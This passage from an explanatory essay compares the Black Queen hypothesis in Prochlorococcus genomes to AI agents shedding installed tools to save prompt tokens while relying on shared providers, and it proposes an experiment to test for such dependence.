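However, a group's total capabilities can grow while its individual members lose some of theirs. The *Prochlorococcus* genomes that Morris and colleagues discuss are small, but together they contain a large variety of genes, many of which appear in only one strain. Biologists call all the genes found across a group its pan-genome, and *The pan-genome as a shared genomic resource* treats it as a resource the group shares. A public registry of tools resembles a pan-genome, and the tools one agent has installed resemble a genome. The registry can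 likewise grow while each agent has fewer tools installed.

Agents have some reason to install fewer skills, because each one takes up prompt space. Removing a 100-token description from a 10,000-token prompt shortens the prompt by 1%, which is five times the percentage of iron that *Prochlorococcus* saves. The Black Queen condition gives a rough rule for when to drop a tool. If 1% fewer tokens is worth 1% of the agent's output, and the agent can do nothing while a shared replacement is down, dropping the tool is worthwhile when the replacement works more than 99% of the time. If only one task in ten needs the tool, the replacement has to work only about 90% of the time.

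The relative savings also grow as an agent drops more tools. Once the prompt is down to 2,000 tokens, removing another 100 saves 5%. Morris and colleagues describe the same effect in cells and suggest that it could make species diverge, with beneficiaries shedding one function after another while a few helpers keep many. They compare these helpers to a Hearts player who "shoots the moon" by deliberately collecting all the bad cards. Such a helper spends resources on every function it keeps, but its place is secure because the others can't live without it. After a disaster, a few surviving helpers would still have all the functions between them. For agents, the equivalent would be a few well-funded general-purpose systems that maintain the tools all the others borrow.

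An agent that deletes a skill usually loses less than a bacterium that loses a gene. The agent can reinstall the skill in seconds if somebody still has a working copy, and the underlying model may be able to rewrite it without one. *Prochlorococcus* could in principle regain *katG* from another species, but an individual cell can't fetch it when peroxide rises. A loss in the model's weights would be more like gene loss. If a developer always trained a model with a shared calculator available, the model might get worse at arithmetic without the calculator, and users couldn't fix that by installing a file.

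To count as Black Queen dependence, a case among AI agents would have to meet several conditions:

- The agents could once do the task without help.
- They lost the ability because others exposed it, and similar agents without access to it kept theirs.
- Losing it saved them something and helped those agents to do better or spread.
- They now do worse when the provider is gone, and can't quickly recover.
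- The advantage of losing it shrinks as providers become rare, so that some agents keep it.

The first two conditions rule out much ordinary outsourcing. An agent that calls someone else's weather service depends on it, but if the agent never had its own, it hasn't lost anything. The last condition distinguishes a Black Queen process from growing dependence alone, where agents keep dropping a capability until the last provider leaves and they all fail.

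Researchers could test for this by giving several groups of agents the same tools, a limited prompt and a long series of tasks. In some groups, agents could call each other's tools, and in the rest they could use only their own. After each round, agents would drop tools that hadn't been useful enough to justify their space in the prompt, and the researchers would replace the worst performers with copies of the best. If agents shed more tools in the sharing groups, the researchers could then remove the main providers and measure how far performance fell and how long it took to recover. They would also have to vary the number of providers to see whether keeping a tool benefits an agent more when few others have it.

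Nobody appears to have published such a test. The experiment with the shared store shows that agents can depend on one another's results, but the researchers created that dependence by splitting the problem among the agents. Huang and colleagues' history of 84,200 public skills shows how authors changed their skills but doesn't track which skills individual agents stopped carrying. The most useful field data would be monthly records of what agents had installed and how often they succeeded when the services they call were down.
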